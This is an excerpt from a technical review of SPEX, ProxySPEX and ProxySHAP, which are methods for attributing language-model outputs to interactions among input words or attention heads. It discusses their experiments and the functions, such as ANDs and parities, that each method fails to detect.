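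They tested a related interpretation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered the puzzle correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX had given negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the warning supports the correct answer. This confirms that the sentence lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that the interaction SPEX reported among "you", "haven't" and "yet" is the cause.

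In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) list SPEX, which Yu co-authored, among several methods for language models that have difficulty passing parts of their evaluation framework. The framework calls for tests on dozens of tasks and in settings with a known correct answer, while the main SPEX experiments covered three datasets.

### Interactions that come with their subgroups

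Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it uses a pattern in the Fourier coefficients that SPEX had found. When a group has a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one member usually have large ones too.

They ran SPEX on 20 inputs each for DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, until R² exceeded 0.9. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and calculated the share of the resulting groups that also had one of the largest coefficients. This share averaged above 80%. The average alone is weak evidence that larger groups are nested, because single features count as fully nested whenever the empty group is on the list. A list with the empty group, 79 single features and 20 pairs made of other features would also reach 80%,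 even though none of the pairs is nested.

A stricter count is more convincing. It includes a group only if the group can be built up one member at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list. Nearly all of the largest coefficients met this condition. The evidence still comes from two fairly small models, neither of which generates text.

Groups can also be nested in Fourier form when the smaller ones have no effects of their own. The AND of four features passes all of these tests because its sixteen Fourier coefficients are equally large, yet unmasking three or fewer of the features never changes its output from the fully masked case. Many of the nested patterns could therefore be ANDs written in Fourier form.

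ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A tree picks its tests greedily, so it finds a large interaction most easily when some of the features involved also have an effect on their own.

The program then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, working from the leaves upwards. At a test on feature i, let p and q be a group's coefficients in the branches where i is masked and visible, respectively. The combined tree gives (p + q)/2 to the group and (p − q)/2 to the group with i added. For the AND, the lowest test has outputs 0 and 1, which gives 1/2 to the empty group and −1/2 to the last feature. Each of the three higher tests halves the values and doubles their number, giving the sixteen coefficients of ±1/16. In the experiments,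 about 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy, and the program can then refit them to the model's outputs.

### Tests of ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. In the main text, they name Llama models with 8 billion parameters for HotpotQA and DROP, but in the appendix they name the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments.

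For n features, the experiments used two to eight times n · log₂(n) calls, which is about 1,000 to 4,000 for 80 features and 7,000 to 28,000 for 400 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso on single features, and the gap widened with more calls. On reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the calls. Total time fell less, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

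The same method works when the features are parts of a model. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads (units that pass information between words) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on history questions. After 5,000 trials, keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with the lasso. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, mattered more in the deeper layers.

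*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for a similar task, finding the heads that a model needs for arithmetic. Modelling interactions was unnecessary for this task, since scores for single heads from 300 trials identified five heads about as well as ProxySPEX did from 500. The comparison was uneven in both directions. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original number of trials but searched only 96 heads, while the single-head method searched all 1,024.

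### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, so any error in the trees becomes an error in the explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* raises this objection and adds that extracting Fourier coefficients from a tree of depth d can produce 4^d of them, and that keeping only some of them loses accuracy. Its method, ProxySHAP, computes each Shapley or Banzhaf interaction score directly from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the trees.

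ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors. Interaction scores are linear, so the score for the model is the score for the trees plus the score for the difference between the model and the trees, which the method estimates from the same maskings. This correction helps for single features and often for pairs, but for larger groups the estimate can be noisier than the error it removes. With n features and groups of up to k, the bound on the estimate's variance grows as n^(k − 1) divided by the number of model calls. With 100 features and k = 3, the correction needs far more than 10,000 calls to be worthwhile, and the paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

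Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ. Its output is again a list of scores for interactions up to a chosen size k, but the trees used to compute them can contain larger interactions.

### Functions that defeat each method

If every pair of words in a 50-word text changes the model's output by the same small amount, with a random sign, then no interaction involves more than two words. An explanation with k = 2 is exact and has 1,275 scores. In Fourier form, about a third of the variation comes from 1,225 pair coefficients of equal size. SPEX has only 256 sums in each of its three rounds, so nearly every sum contains several of these coefficients, and SPEX can decode few of them.

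The parity of five features has the opposite effect. It has one Fourier coefficient, which SPEX can find, but an explanation with k = 4 under equal weights explains none of its variation. Boosted trees also have trouble, because no single feature changes the average output, so a greedy tree has no basis for choosing its first split. They performed poorly when Butler and colleagues tested them on a function made of ten random parities of five features each. It isn't clear that language models compute anything like a parity of five words.

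An AND of ten words is more plausible, for instance when an answer depends on every part of a long condition. It has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of 1/1,024 each, too small for SPEX to detect. Only about seven of 7,000 random maskings keep all ten words, so the trees have almost no examples to learn it from. Missing the AND barely lowers R² when the model has other strong effects, because the AND is inactive on nearly all the test maskings, but it may determine the whole prediction on the unmasked text. The pooled maskings of 2024 include the full input, so they could in principle find the AND as a single Möbius coefficient, but only if the model's many small interactions did not obscure it.
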